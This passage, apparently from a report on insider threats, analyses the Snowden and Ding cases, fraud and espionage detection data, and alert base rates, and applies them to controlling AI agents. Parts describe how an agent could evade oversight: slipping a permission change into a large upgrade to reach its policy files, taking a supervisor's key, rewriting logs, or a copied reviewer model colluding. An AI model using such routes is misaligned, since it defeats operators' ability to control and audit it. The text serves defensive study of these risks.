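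### Why bulk copying looked like work

At a June 2013 hearing, transcribed in *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*, Alexander said that a systems administrator helps run a network and set "the auditing and stuff". The NSA had about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors.

As an administrator, Snowden could move large numbers of files between servers and search other employees' personal network drives. He could also use the bulk-download tools that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrative work. According to the House Intelligence Committee, none of his methods required advanced computer skills.

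Many of the documents were easy to reach anyway. Officials interviewed for NPR's *Officials* (2013) said the leaked documents came from a file-sharing area on the NSA's internal website, which anyone with the right top-secret clearance could access. Intelligence agencies had expanded this kind of sharing after the September 11 attacks, when they realised they had known too little about one another's work.

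One of Snowden's tasks was to move especially sensitive documents from this area to a more secure location. SBS's *Comment* explains that the NSA would tag the documents there to track who read and shared them, partly to catch improper copying. Snowden was therefore helping to introduce a control against the kind of copying he was doing.

The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's copying did not trigger them because his job involved transferring large amounts of data. He had permission to move data within the network, but not to remove it for disclosure. A rule based only on the transfers could not have distinguished copying for his job from copying for disclosure. A rule applied where data left the network would have been more likely to work.

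In 2012, a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held far more data than most and asked him about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job, and the public record contains no evidence that anyone checked it.

The NSA also logged what people did on ordinary desktop computers, but Snowden used a physical desktop to run a virtual computer hosted on a server, which left a gap that he exploited. The House Intelligence Committee found no evidence that the NSA knew about the gap. In March 2013 he moved to a new job with access to more documents but without this kind of workstation. He then drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours to copy files, though his new job gave him no reason to go there.

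No alarm identified Snowden. According to the review, he had copied documents without authorisation for about ten months before he left. He first tried to contact a journalist in December 2012. In May 2013 he told his employer that he needed medical leave and flew to Hong Kong. When he failed to return, his employer began looking for him and reported him to NSA security on 5 June. The first story appeared the same day, and Snowden identified himself as the source four days later.

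Some narrower controls may have worked. Alexander said that the NSA's database of Americans' telephone records required special certificates and that he wasn't aware that Snowden had had access. He testified less than two weeks after the first story, before investigators had all the facts. The memo about the shared certificate also describes an access control that refused Snowden until a colleague helped him. The software then applied its rules correctly, but it treated Snowden as his colleague.

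### Two-person control

The NSA responded with 40 measures it called "Secure the Net". They included two-person control, fewer privileged accounts and closer monitoring of administrators. Lonny Anderson, the NSA's chief technology officer, told NPR that people with privileged access were "not going to do anything alone".

Two-person control means that one person cannot carry out a sensitive action without another. As Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* describes the NSA's proposal, two people of comparable authority and experience would have to be present before anyone could access highly sensitive data. Software can enforce a similar rule without putting both people in the same room. If an administrator wants to copy a folder to a removable drive, the sequence might be:

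1. The administrator submits a request that names the files, the destination and the reason. The system holds the request.
2. The system sends it to a second administrator, who has no part in the task.
3. The second administrator looks at the files and confirms the reason with the team that supposedly needs them.
4. If everything matches, the second administrator approves the request with separate credentials.
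5. The system makes exactly the copy in the request. Any change to the files or destination cancels the approval.
6. The system records both people's actions in a log that neither can alter.

The House Intelligence Committee concluded that two-person control over removable media and a few other simple changes would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. The committee was judging in hindsight, so its conclusion is weaker evidence about an insider who could plan around the same measures.

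The main drawback of two-person control is the time it takes. If 1,000 administrators each made ten sensitive changes a day and each check took five minutes, the checks would occupy more than 100 people full-time. They would also delay urgent repairs, which is one reason to reserve two-person control for the most dangerous actions. Congress directed the NSA to apply the rule to only some tiers of administrators.

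A two-person rule is weak when the second person approves by habit. Nearly every request is harmless, so a reviewer who has approved thousands of them has little reason to expect the next one to be different. If the reviewer reads one request in ten and approves the rest without reading them, a harmful request has at least a 90% chance of getting through, and the log will still show two approvals. An insider who knows the reviewers can also choose the least careful one, or submit the request at the end of a busy shift.

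Snowden's colleague was a trusted employee with his own credentials, and he typed his password into Snowden's computer because Snowden asked him to. A reviewer like him would probably have approved Snowden's requests too. An organisation can reduce this risk by assigning reviewers at random and occasionally inserting a request that they should refuse. The share of these test requests that reviewers approve is a rough estimate of how often they miss real ones.

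Separation of duties, a related safeguard, divides a process so that nobody holds all the powers needed to misuse it. One team might run the servers while another controls the logs, so an administrator who copies files cannot also erase the evidence. Under two-person control, by contrast, both people take part in the same action. Either safeguard fails if one person obtains another's credentials, because the software will then treat that person as two different people.

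### What the auditors found in 2016

Three years after the leak, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 measures. The auditors chose these seven because they considered them especially important for security, so the results may not represent the other 33.

| Measure | What the auditors found |
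|---|---|
| Define tiers of administrator access | Done |
| Count administrators and remove access they did not need | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly done, with some high-risk users left out |
| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
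| Reduce the number of people who may transfer data on removable media | Not done effectively |

Two-stage authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical token, in addition to a password. It would make a captured password much less useful, but it would not stop a colleague from logging in on someone else's behalf.

The auditors visited four sites and, at three of them, saw unlocked server racks in rooms that the two-person rule was meant to protect. Even if two people have to enter such a room together, one could still reach the equipment while the other looks away.

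The NSA could not show that it had reduced the number of privileged users, because it had not known how many it had before the leak. Officials had kept the count in a spreadsheet they no longer had. The list of people authorised to transfer data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. The NSA made those people reapply, compared the number of applications with an unsupported estimate of the earlier total, and declared a reduction. The number of people approved to transfer data then rose steadily over the next year. The number of privileged users also rose after the NSA made some of them reapply.

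The failure to monitor privileged users matters most here. In 2013, Alexander said the NSA was "now putting in place" the ability to track its administrators, according to Dark Reading's *Snowden's Real Job*. In 2016, the technology still didn't cover all of them.

The NSA agreed with the auditors' recommendations but argued that it had acted urgently and that its layers of defence had significantly reduced the risk, although nothing could eliminate it. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that some risk would always remain, but found that the NSA had reported some measures as complete when they were only partly complete. An AI operator can make the same mistake if it counts the rules it has written without checking which agents and tools they cover.

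### When an AI agent administers its own controls

The public evidence does not show that Snowden changed any access rules or deleted any logs. He didn't need to, because his existing powers and a colleague's certificate were enough. The danger for policy layers comes from his role as an administrator. An administrator who can configure auditing may be able to switch it off, and an AI agent with similar powers may be able to disable the software that checks it.

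Rules bind an agent only while it cannot change the rules, their configuration, the credentials or the logs. Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor already cover the first two. An agent that obtains a supervisor's key can approve its own requests. An agent that controls the log storage could rebuild even a chain of linked entries, like the one in Microsoft's toolkit, unless the operator keeps a copy of the latest link elsewhere.

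It is fairly easy to keep all four out of reach of the retailer's complaints agent, which has no reason to touch any of them. It is much harder with an agent that writes and deploys infrastructure code, the files that describe an organisation's servers, networks and access permissions. Other software builds or changes the systems to match these files, so the agent's ordinary work may include changing settings the policy layer depends on.

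Suppose the retailer has a second agent that maintains its servers, and a rule forbids this agent from editing the policy files. The agent proposes a 400-line upgrade. One line adds the agent's account to a group that can write to the folder where those files are stored. The upgrade does not edit the policy files, so it complies with the rule. Once the retailer deploys it, the agent can write to that folder.

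A better check would work out what permissions would exist after the upgrade and block any change that gave the agent a route to the policy files. Software can do this deterministically if it has a complete model of the permissions. But the retailer would also have to protect the logs, network routes, backups and deployment tools, because any of these could give the agent an indirect way to alter or bypass the policy layer.

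The simplest protection is to keep the policy layer out of the agent's reach. The retailer could run it in a separate account, with credentials that no agent holds, and send its logs to storage the agent cannot alter. The retailer could also separate duties so that the agent can write code but not deploy it. The deployment instructions need the same protection, because they are often stored with the code that the agent edits.

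If an agent makes 300 changes a day and each takes five minutes to review, people would need 25 hours to review them all, and they would be likely to approve changes by habit. It makes more sense for software to pick out the changes that affect permissions, logging or deployment, and for people to review only those. The selection software then becomes part of the controls, so the agent must not be able to change it either.

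A second AI model could review far more changes than people can. But if it is a copy of the first, it may share the same wrong aim and deliberately approve a harmful change. A different model would be more independent. The reviewing model should examine the code and the permissions the code would create, and get the reason for the change from the person who requested the work, to avoid the mistake Société Générale's control staff made with Kerviel.

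## Linwei Ding at Google: copying past data-loss rules

Unlike Snowden, who helped run the systems that enforced the NSA's rules, Google software engineer Linwei Ding got past his employer's rules by changing the format of the files he took. In 2022 and 2023 he copied confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account, while secretly working for one Chinese start-up and then founding another.

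The fullest account is the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). Its claims are allegations, but at trial Ding's lawyers mainly argued that the documents were not trade secrets, rather than disputing that he had copied them.

### The verdict and the sentence

The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

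On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which made up half of the verdict, for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Part of the problem was that the uploads ended in spring 2023, while the evidence of Ding's interest in working with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. At an earlier hearing, Chhabria had said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent during the uploads from that later interest (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*).

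The theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller reports a $2,500 fine, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000.

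By 19 October, Ding was appealing and the US State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Prosecutors can also appeal the acquittal, but they had announced no plan to do so when The Next Web published *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

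### What the software looked for

Data-loss prevention is software that inspects files leaving a company's machines and flags or blocks those that match its rules, much like a policy layer for staff. The rules can look for:

- a label or property of the file, such as "Confidential" or the name of the company as author
- a pattern in the text, such as a payment card number
- a match with a stored copy of a sensitive document
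- a forbidden destination, such as a removable drive or a personal account

Google's system "monitored and logged certain data transfers", according to the Department of Justice. Google also logged what employees did on its network, including transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. The indictment does not list the rules Google used to decide which transfers deserved attention.

Ding copied the contents of documents into new files on his work laptop and uploaded the new files. A Google security manager testified that this removed information identifying Google as the author and let him evade the company's internal security systems (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). The new files contained the same technical details, but a check on authorship would find no match.

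The software may therefore have applied its rules correctly. Google cared about whether a file contained its secrets, and authorship is a convenient substitute for that. Recognizing a secret requires a judgment about meaning, which an exact rule can only approximate.

Ding uploaded the files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in the second. By the trial, the count was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors alleged that 105 of these contained trade secrets. The total averages fewer than four documents a day, so if Ding had spread the uploads evenly, a daily limit would have had to be very low to stop him.

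Ding broke written rules in his employment agreement, which barred him from using confidential information for anything except Google's benefit and from outside work that competed with Google's business. But Google couldn't enforce the second rule without knowing about his outside work, and he never disclosed it.

### How Google found out

On 24 November 2023, while still employed by Google, Ding pitched his company, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing. The Wire China (2026), which attended the trial, describes him on stage at a demo day run by the investment firm MiraclePlus. Google did not yet know that he was publicly presenting himself as the head of an AI company.

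On 2 December, while in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account, and Google noticed. The Department of Justice does not explain why Google caught this upload after missing the earlier ones.

A Google investigator questioned Ding on 8 December. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job. He did not mention the earlier uploads or either Chinese company.

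Google could have used its logs that day to show that his statement was false, but the indictment describes no search of his upload history until three weeks later. In December, Ding also downloaded the stolen documents from his personal cloud account to his own laptop, according to Courthouse News. No rule on files leaving Google's network could have stopped this, because the files had already left.

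Ding resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December, Google learned of the Beijing pitch. It suspended his network access, locked his work laptop remotely and searched his network history, which revealed the year of uploads. Bloomberg Government also reported that the lockout followed news of the pitch. Neither account identifies who told Google.

At about the same time, investigators checked the cameras at the entrance to Ding's building. Badge records suggested that he had been at his US office on 4, 6 and 8 December, but the footage showed another employee scanning his badge. That employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so he would appear to be at work. Prosecutors repeated this account at trial and identified the employee as one of Ding's former interns. On the day Ding assured the investigator that he was staying, he was in China and his badge was scanned in the US.

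Google retrieved Ding's work laptop and phone on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched his home two days later, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing. A search of his personal accounts the following week found the files. Google discovered the full series of uploads about 19 months after the first one.

### Combining weak signals

Each sign had a possible innocent explanation, and a rule on file transfers could have produced only some of them:

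| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Could a file-transfer rule have produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Upload on 2 December | Keeping a record of his own work | Yes |
| Resignation | An ordinary change of job | No |
| Pitch in Beijing | A side business that used none of Google's secrets | No |
| Someone else scanning his badge | Hiding an unapproved trip | No |
| A year of earlier uploads | Hard to find, given their number and his signed statement | Yes, but Google's rules missed them |

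The signs were much stronger together. The upload showed that Ding was moving Google's files to a private account. The pitch revealed a motive, because his company planned to build the kind of system described in Google's documents. The badge scans showed that he was willing to deceive Google about where he was, which made his explanation for the upload less credible.

The effect can be put in numbers. Evidence that is *L* times as likely from a thief as from an honest employee multiplies the odds of theft by *L*. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the multipliers combine:

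odds after the evidence = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

Suppose that one employee in 10,000 is stealing documents, and that the upload, the pitch and the badge scans multiply the odds of theft by 20, 30 and 50 respectively. These figures are invented for illustration. The upload alone raises the probability of theft to about one in 500, which is too low to justify locking an engineer out. The upload and the pitch together raise it to about 6%, and all three signs raise it to 75%.

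The last figure is too high if several signs have the same innocent explanation. An engineer with a secret but otherwise honest side business might both pitch it in Beijing and ask a friend to cover for the trip. The badge scans would be less surprising once Google knew about the pitch. If this reduced their multiplier from 50 to 5, the final probability would be about 23%. That is still a very good reason to search the logs, which could settle the matter because they showed the copying itself.

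The signs were also useful because they came from separate sources. Ding could change a file's format, give an investigator a false explanation and arrange badge scans, but he had much less control over the cameras or over who heard about a public presentation.

Google already compared some records automatically. According to the Department of Justice, an "Impossible Location Signal" alerted Google's security team if an employee's account connected from one place while the employee's badge opened a door in another. The false scans might have triggered this alert if Ding had connected from a Chinese network address on the same days. The indictment does not report such an alert, and Google checked the camera footage only after it had other suspicions.

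Outside information could also reveal patterns in old logs. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). An upload log contains the dates, but only someone who also knew about the investor meetings could recognise the pattern.

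### The rule that would have worked

A fairly simple rule against sending any file from a work machine to a personal cloud account would have blocked every upload in the indictment. The rule applies regardless of a file's content, so Ding could not have evaded it by copying a document into a new file. The software enforcing it would have to identify the account as well as the website, because Ding's personal accounts were with Google's own services.

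The block might well have stopped Ding, or at least pushed him towards a slower method, such as photographing his screen. He was not an especially sophisticated thief. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This supports stricter rules, although it is weaker evidence that they would stop an adversary who plans carefully around them.

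The burden would fall mainly on honest staff. Employees save payslips, tax forms and family documents to personal accounts, and engineers may need outside accounts to test a cloud service as a customer would. Google could let people request exceptions, but someone would have to review them. The defence said that more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents Ding took. If that many people each requested one exception a month and each review took five minutes, Google would need more than 80 full-time reviewers.

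A narrower rule could block only confidential documents, but it would depend on accurate labels. Ding's lawyers argued that some of the 105 documents had no confidentiality notice and that Google's staff did not understand the labelling system. They told the jury in opening statements that another file, an image of a cartoon, was labelled "Confidential", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). With labels like these, the rule would miss real secrets and block harmless files.

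The defence had an interest in making Google's security look poor. The Department of Justice maintained that Google allowed only employees whose duties related to the trade secrets to access them. The jury's verdict also implies that Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, since the legal definition of a trade secret requires them, but reasonable measures can still include unreliable labels.

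Matching the text of outgoing files against stored copies of sensitive documents would avoid the problem of missing authorship. It would probably have caught much of what Ding copied word for word, but it would be less reliable for diagrams and paraphrases, and it could raise false alarms over material Google had already published in its patents. Google would also have to decide which documents to store, which brings back the labelling problem.

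Tracking where data came from, as Tether does, would be harder to evade because a new file would inherit its source's restrictions. But an engineer's own notes could become impossible to share if they drew on even one restricted page.

Narrower access might have reduced the loss too. Ding worked on software for graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company, but he also took designs for tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google develops itself. Strictly applying least privilege might have denied him some of the TPU designs. However, according to the indictment, his job entitled him to information about the data centres' hardware as well as their software. Engineers who integrate such systems often need to know how the other parts behave, so tighter limits could slow them down.

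The rule on destinations would disrupt an AI agent's legitimate work much less than an employee's. An agent has no payslips to save and no private cloud account, so its operator can usually list the few places its work requires it to send data and block all others. Such a block would stop an agent from copying files as Ding did, but not from leaking their contents in a permitted message.

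## What exposes insiders, and how often alarms are false

Hanssen, Kerviel, Snowden and Ding were unusual people, and their cases are well documented because the damage was serious. Larger collections of cases are a better guide to what normally exposes an insider, although they can't include insiders nobody discovered.

### How frauds come to light

The largest collection of cases is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest *Report to the Nations* by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers people who use their jobs to enrich themselves by deliberately misusing their employer's resources. In 2025 the ACFE asked its examiners to describe the largest such case they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402, which came from 143 countries and territories.

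The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection and cost $104,000. The main routes to detection were:

| What exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| A tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
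| Surveillance or other monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Some of these people know things that no internal log records, for example that a purchasing manager asked a supplier for a bribe. Organisations with a formal way to report suspicions took a median of 11 months to detect fraud, compared with 17 months for those without one.

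The 3% figure for automated monitoring is not the share of frauds that such systems catch, because many of the organisations may not have had one, and a tip may have arrived before the software raised an alarm. Automated monitoring exposed frauds five months sooner than tips did, although those frauds may have been easier to detect. ACFE also found that organisations that proactively monitored their data had roughly half the losses and detected fraud in roughly half the time. Monitoring may not explain all of the difference, since an organisation that invests in it may also be better run in other ways.

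More than half of the frauds happened because a control was missing or someone overrode an existing one. This somewhat supports stricter rules, although the examiners were judging in hindsight. In 49% of the cases, there was more than one perpetrator. Two-person control would have been less useful against these frauds, because it depends on the second person being honest.

### Spies and saboteurs

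*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. The study comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), set up by the US Department of Defense. Most of the 209 were convicted spies, but the database also includes people who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if the evidence of espionage was clear. Researchers coded the cases mainly from public sources such as press reports and books.

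The authorities intercepted 54 of the 209 before they passed on any information. Thirty-eight of the other 155 spied for less than a year, and 56 spied for five years or more.

Some of these people were caught through the recipient of the secrets, not because their employer noticed something. Brian Orr, a computer engineer who had worked for the US Air Force, sold sensitive data for $5,000 to an undercover FBI agent he thought represented China. Hassan Abujihaad, a sailor, sent classified plans for a naval voyage to the operators of an extremist website in London, and investigators found the plans on a disk at one operator's home. Abujihaad's former roommate, whom the FBI had arrested over a separate plot, later said that Abujihaad had panicked and deleted his emails when he heard about the operator's arrest.

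CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has published a series of studies of insiders. In one that Herbig summarises, Band and colleagues (2006) compared American spies with insiders who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. They reached six conclusions about both groups:

1. Most had personal traits that raised the risk, such as chronic resentment or a strong reaction to discipline.
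2. Stressful events, including punishment at work, contributed in most cases.
3. Worrying behaviour was often visible before and during the offence.
4. Many took technical actions that could have alerted their employer.
5. In many cases, the employer ignored or failed to detect rule violations.
6. Weak physical and electronic access controls made the offences easier.

The sixth point favours better rules, while the third, fourth and fifth favour better monitoring. But the study compared two groups of offenders, so it can't show how often honest employees have the same traits or experiences.

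### Indicators that recur

The most common warning signs involve money. ACFE found that 39% of fraudsters lived beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties. In Herbig's study, 33% of the spies had trouble with debt and 21% showed unexplained wealth while they were spying. But money was a motive for only 28% of the spies who began after 1990, down from 45% of those who began in the 1980s. In the recent group, 68% received no payment, so a check for unexplained wealth would probably miss most of them.

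About 45% of fraudsters had a setback or worry at work before or during the fraud, such as a poor performance review, fear of losing their job or being refused a promotion.

Earlier rule-breaking is harder to measure. Band and colleagues found that employers often overlooked it, as the FBI did with Hanssen's computer break-in. Of the fraudsters in ACFE's survey, 85% had no known history of discipline for fraud. Some may have broken rules earlier without anyone recording it, but a check of disciplinary files would not have identified them.

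Unusual access, such as copying far more files than usual, is the indicator that software can monitor most directly. Unusual access and rule-breaking are also the indicators that apply most naturally to AI agents.

Other indicators look like warnings only after an arrest. PERSEREC recorded whether each spy had recently married, moved house or begun an affair. A scale by Shaw and colleagues (2013), which Herbig also describes, counts births, moves and promotions among the stresses that may push someone towards an insider crime. Most people experience several of these events during their careers. Much of PERSEREC's information also comes from accounts written after the spying was public, when journalists and former colleagues were looking for explanations. A coworker who calls a convicted spy greedy might not have said so before the spying was known.

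### No comparison with honest employees

ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters displayed at least one behavioural "red flag", but the survey asked about 20 traits, including irritability, family problems and a "wheeler-dealer" attitude. If each trait applied to just 5% of honest employees, and the traits were independent, 64% of honest employees would have at least one (1 − 0.95^20). The true share is probably lower because the same people tend to have several of these traits, but the survey gives no figure for honest employees to compare with the 84%. The examiners also knew that the person they were describing was guilty.

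The multiplier *L* in the calculation for Ding was the rate of a sign among thieves divided by its rate among honest employees, and a collection of known offenders provides only the first rate. If 4% of honest employees appear to live beyond their means, compared with 39% of fraudsters, *L* is about 10 and the sign is quite useful. If 20% of honest employees do, *L* is only about 2.

Collections of known cases are also biased towards insiders who are easy to catch. Suppose half of all insiders spend their money conspicuously, and employers catch 60% of these but only 20% of the discreet ones. Three-quarters of the known insiders would then be conspicuous spenders, and an investigator relying on this figure would look even harder for the type that employers already catch more often.

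The same bias affects estimates of how long insiders escape detection. Only 18% of those who began spying after 1990 continued for five years or more, compared with 37% of those who began before 1980, a decline Herbig calls "heartening". But the data end in 2015, so they would not include someone who began in 2005 and stayed hidden for 15 years. The authorities have had decades to find people who began in the 1960s. At least some of the decline may therefore reflect spies who are still undetected.

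### A colleague's suspicion: Ana Montes

Tips expose many insiders, but people are reluctant to report colleagues. In a 1994 poll sponsored by PERSEREC, half of respondents said that someone who sees a person break security rules should report it immediately, and half favoured first advising the person to stop. Herbig cites later research in which employees said they would report behaviour that was serious and clearly related to security, such as keeping classified documents at home, but were less willing to report drinking or marital problems.

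Ana Montes gave her colleagues little of that clear evidence. She spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which provides intelligence to the US military. According to the Pentagon inspector general's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), Cuba recruited her in 1984, the year before she joined the agency. She later received a national intelligence award. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, and a court sentenced her to 25 years in prison.

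According to the FBI, Montes took no documents home. She memorised what she read at work and typed it up on her own laptop in the evening. Her job entitled her to read the material, so her reading would have looked like normal work in an access log. Blocking removable drives or personal cloud accounts would not have stopped her, because she never copied a file at the office.

In 1996 a colleague told a DIA security officer that he had a feeling, but no proof, that Montes was under the influence of Cuban intelligence. The officer interviewed her, but she admitted nothing, and he filed the matter away. Four years later he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, and he told the bureau about Montes.

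In 1996 the colleague's report about Montes would have looked like a false alarm. It became valuable when separate evidence pointed to a Cuban spy and the officer remembered it. DoD OIG describes the investigation after she became a suspect as "a model of efficiency and effectiveness". The much longer delay came before that, while the evidence against her was too weak to stand out.

### Planting insiders in real data

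The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran an insider-threat programme, Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), that avoided some of the limits of case collections. It obtained real computer records from about 5,500 people at an unnamed organisation. Software on their computers recorded logins, emails, instant messages, printing, web browsing and file access, producing about 1,000 records per person each day.

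*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg et al., 2013) describes a test of insider-threat detectors. An independent team led by CERT invented malicious activity that resembled past cases and added it to the records of real users whose normal work suited the role. The researchers who built the detectors did not learn which users had been chosen until they had produced their results.

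In the main scenario, three employees conspired over email and instant messages to steal their employer's intellectual property and start a new company. The September 2012 data contained 13 planted insiders, whose malicious activity covered 98 user-days (a user-day is everything one person did on one day). The October data contained six planted insiders and 44 malicious user-days.

Each detector ranked user-days from most to least suspicious. Three of them produced these results for September:

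| What the detector looked for | Planted user-days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader recruiting others to steal intellectual property | 9 | 43 | 48 | 0.81 |
| Combinations of activity that were unusual for that user | 2 | 3 | 72 | 0.97 |
| Unusual use of files, especially on removable drives | 0 | 17 | 54 | 0.88 |

The detector of unusual combinations had an excellent AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random planted user-day above a random ordinary one. Yet only two of its top 50 results were planted user-days. An analyst would have had to review 5,000 user-days to find 72 of the 98 planted ones. At ten minutes per user-day, this would take about five people a month of full-time work.

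The detector designed for a conspiracy had a lower AUC but was much more useful at the top of the list, although 41 of its top 50 results were false alarms. It also skipped 33 of the planted user-days because they did not fit its pattern. A detector of unusual web activity did no better than chance because the planted insiders used the web little. The results therefore depend heavily on which crimes the testers chose to plant. Senator and colleagues described their system as "not yet ready for deployment".

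These figures also understate how useful the rankings could be, because an analyst who finds one conspirator can search for the others. Goldberg, Young and colleagues reported in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* that October's two conspiracies first appeared at ranks 13 and 17 on the best detector's list. An analyst working down that list would have had a lead on both after reviewing 17 of the month's roughly 150,000 user-days.

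### Combining weak signals

Goldberg and colleagues extended the test to 16 months of data, with 54 planted instances of 28 different scenarios. Different detectors performed best in different months, so an organisation could not have known in advance which one to trust. The researchers therefore combined them:

1. Each detector nominated its most suspicious 1% of user-days, and the researchers pooled these nominations into a rough consensus.
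2. They started with the detector that agreed most closely with the consensus.
3. They considered the other detectors, beginning with those least like the current combination, and kept each one only if the combined scores still matched the consensus at least as well as before.

This combination needed no information about the planted insiders, but its AUC, which ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 over the 16 months, was typically within about 5% of the best detector's. It also beat detectors designed for particular crimes in nearly every comparison, even when the planted crime resembled the one a detector was designed for.

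Signs that are weak individually also helped detection. Senator and colleagues built a detector that looked for unusual combinations of features, and its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.79 when they removed the 29 features that varied least among users. They concluded that analysts who focus on a few obvious indicators would probably miss the combinations that matter.

The test probably made detection look easier than it is. Each scenario lasted no more than a month. Goldberg and colleagues cite CERT's finding that two-thirds of known insider scenarios develop in less than a month, but the median fraud in ACFE's survey lasted a year. A patient insider can spread the same theft over many more days, so that no single day looks unusual. The planted insiders also could not study the detectors and change their behaviour, except as the CERT team had scripted.

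The true rate of false alarms is also unknown, because the researchers counted all the real employees as innocent. If a detector had found a thief among them, they would have recorded it as a false alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag honest people if insiders are rare. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, five of whom are insiders, and its monitoring system flags 90% of insiders and 1% of honest employees. On average, it will flag 4.5 insiders and about 100 honest employees, so only about 4% of its alerts will be correct.

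More generally, if π is the share of staff who are insiders, *d* is the share of insiders the system flags and *f* is its false alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Catching more insiders hardly raises the share of alerts that are real, which would still be under 5% if the system flagged all five. The false alarm rate matters far more. For half of the alerts to be real, the system could flag only about one in 2,200 honest employees.

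An alert is still informative, because a flagged employee is more than 80 times as likely to be an insider as a random colleague. That is enough reason to spend ten minutes looking at a log, but not to suspend someone. False alarms also accumulate, so if the system flags a random 1% of honest staff every month, about 11% of them will have been flagged within a year.

A second signal can make a large difference. Suppose this one flags 80% of insiders and 5% of honest employees, which makes it considerably worse than the original system. The results depend on how the organisation combines the two:

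| When the organisation raises an alert | Insiders flagged, out of 5 | Honest employees flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original system flags someone | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Both signals flag someone, and their errors are independent | 3.6 | 5 | 42% |
| Both signals flag someone, but half of the original false alarms also trigger the second signal | 3.6 | 50 | 7% |
| Either signal flags someone, and their errors are independent | 4.9 | 595 | 1% |

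Requiring both signals raises the share of alerts that are real from 4% to 42%, but it also raises the average number of insiders missed from 0.5 to 1.4. Most of the benefit disappears if both signals are wrong in the same cases, so combining two rules based on the same log is likely to help less than combining a log with a colleague's report.

Requiring both signals also helps an insider who can avoid one of them. If the DIA had investigated only people who had both aroused a colleague's suspicion and copied files, it would never have investigated Montes. It is safer to use the second signal to decide which alerts to examine first, and to keep the rest on file.

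The same arithmetic applies to software that monitors AI agents. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of alerts from Auto Mode, Anthropic's AI monitor, would be real at the rates Sistla and colleagues measured. When Auto Mode is given Tether's policy in writing, it raises fewer false alarms, which would increase the share of real alerts to about 2.5%. An operator can tolerate more false alarms about agents than an employer can about staff, because pausing a harmless run wastes some time, while false suspicion can hold up a person's career for years.

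## AI agents that exceeded their authority in tests in 2026

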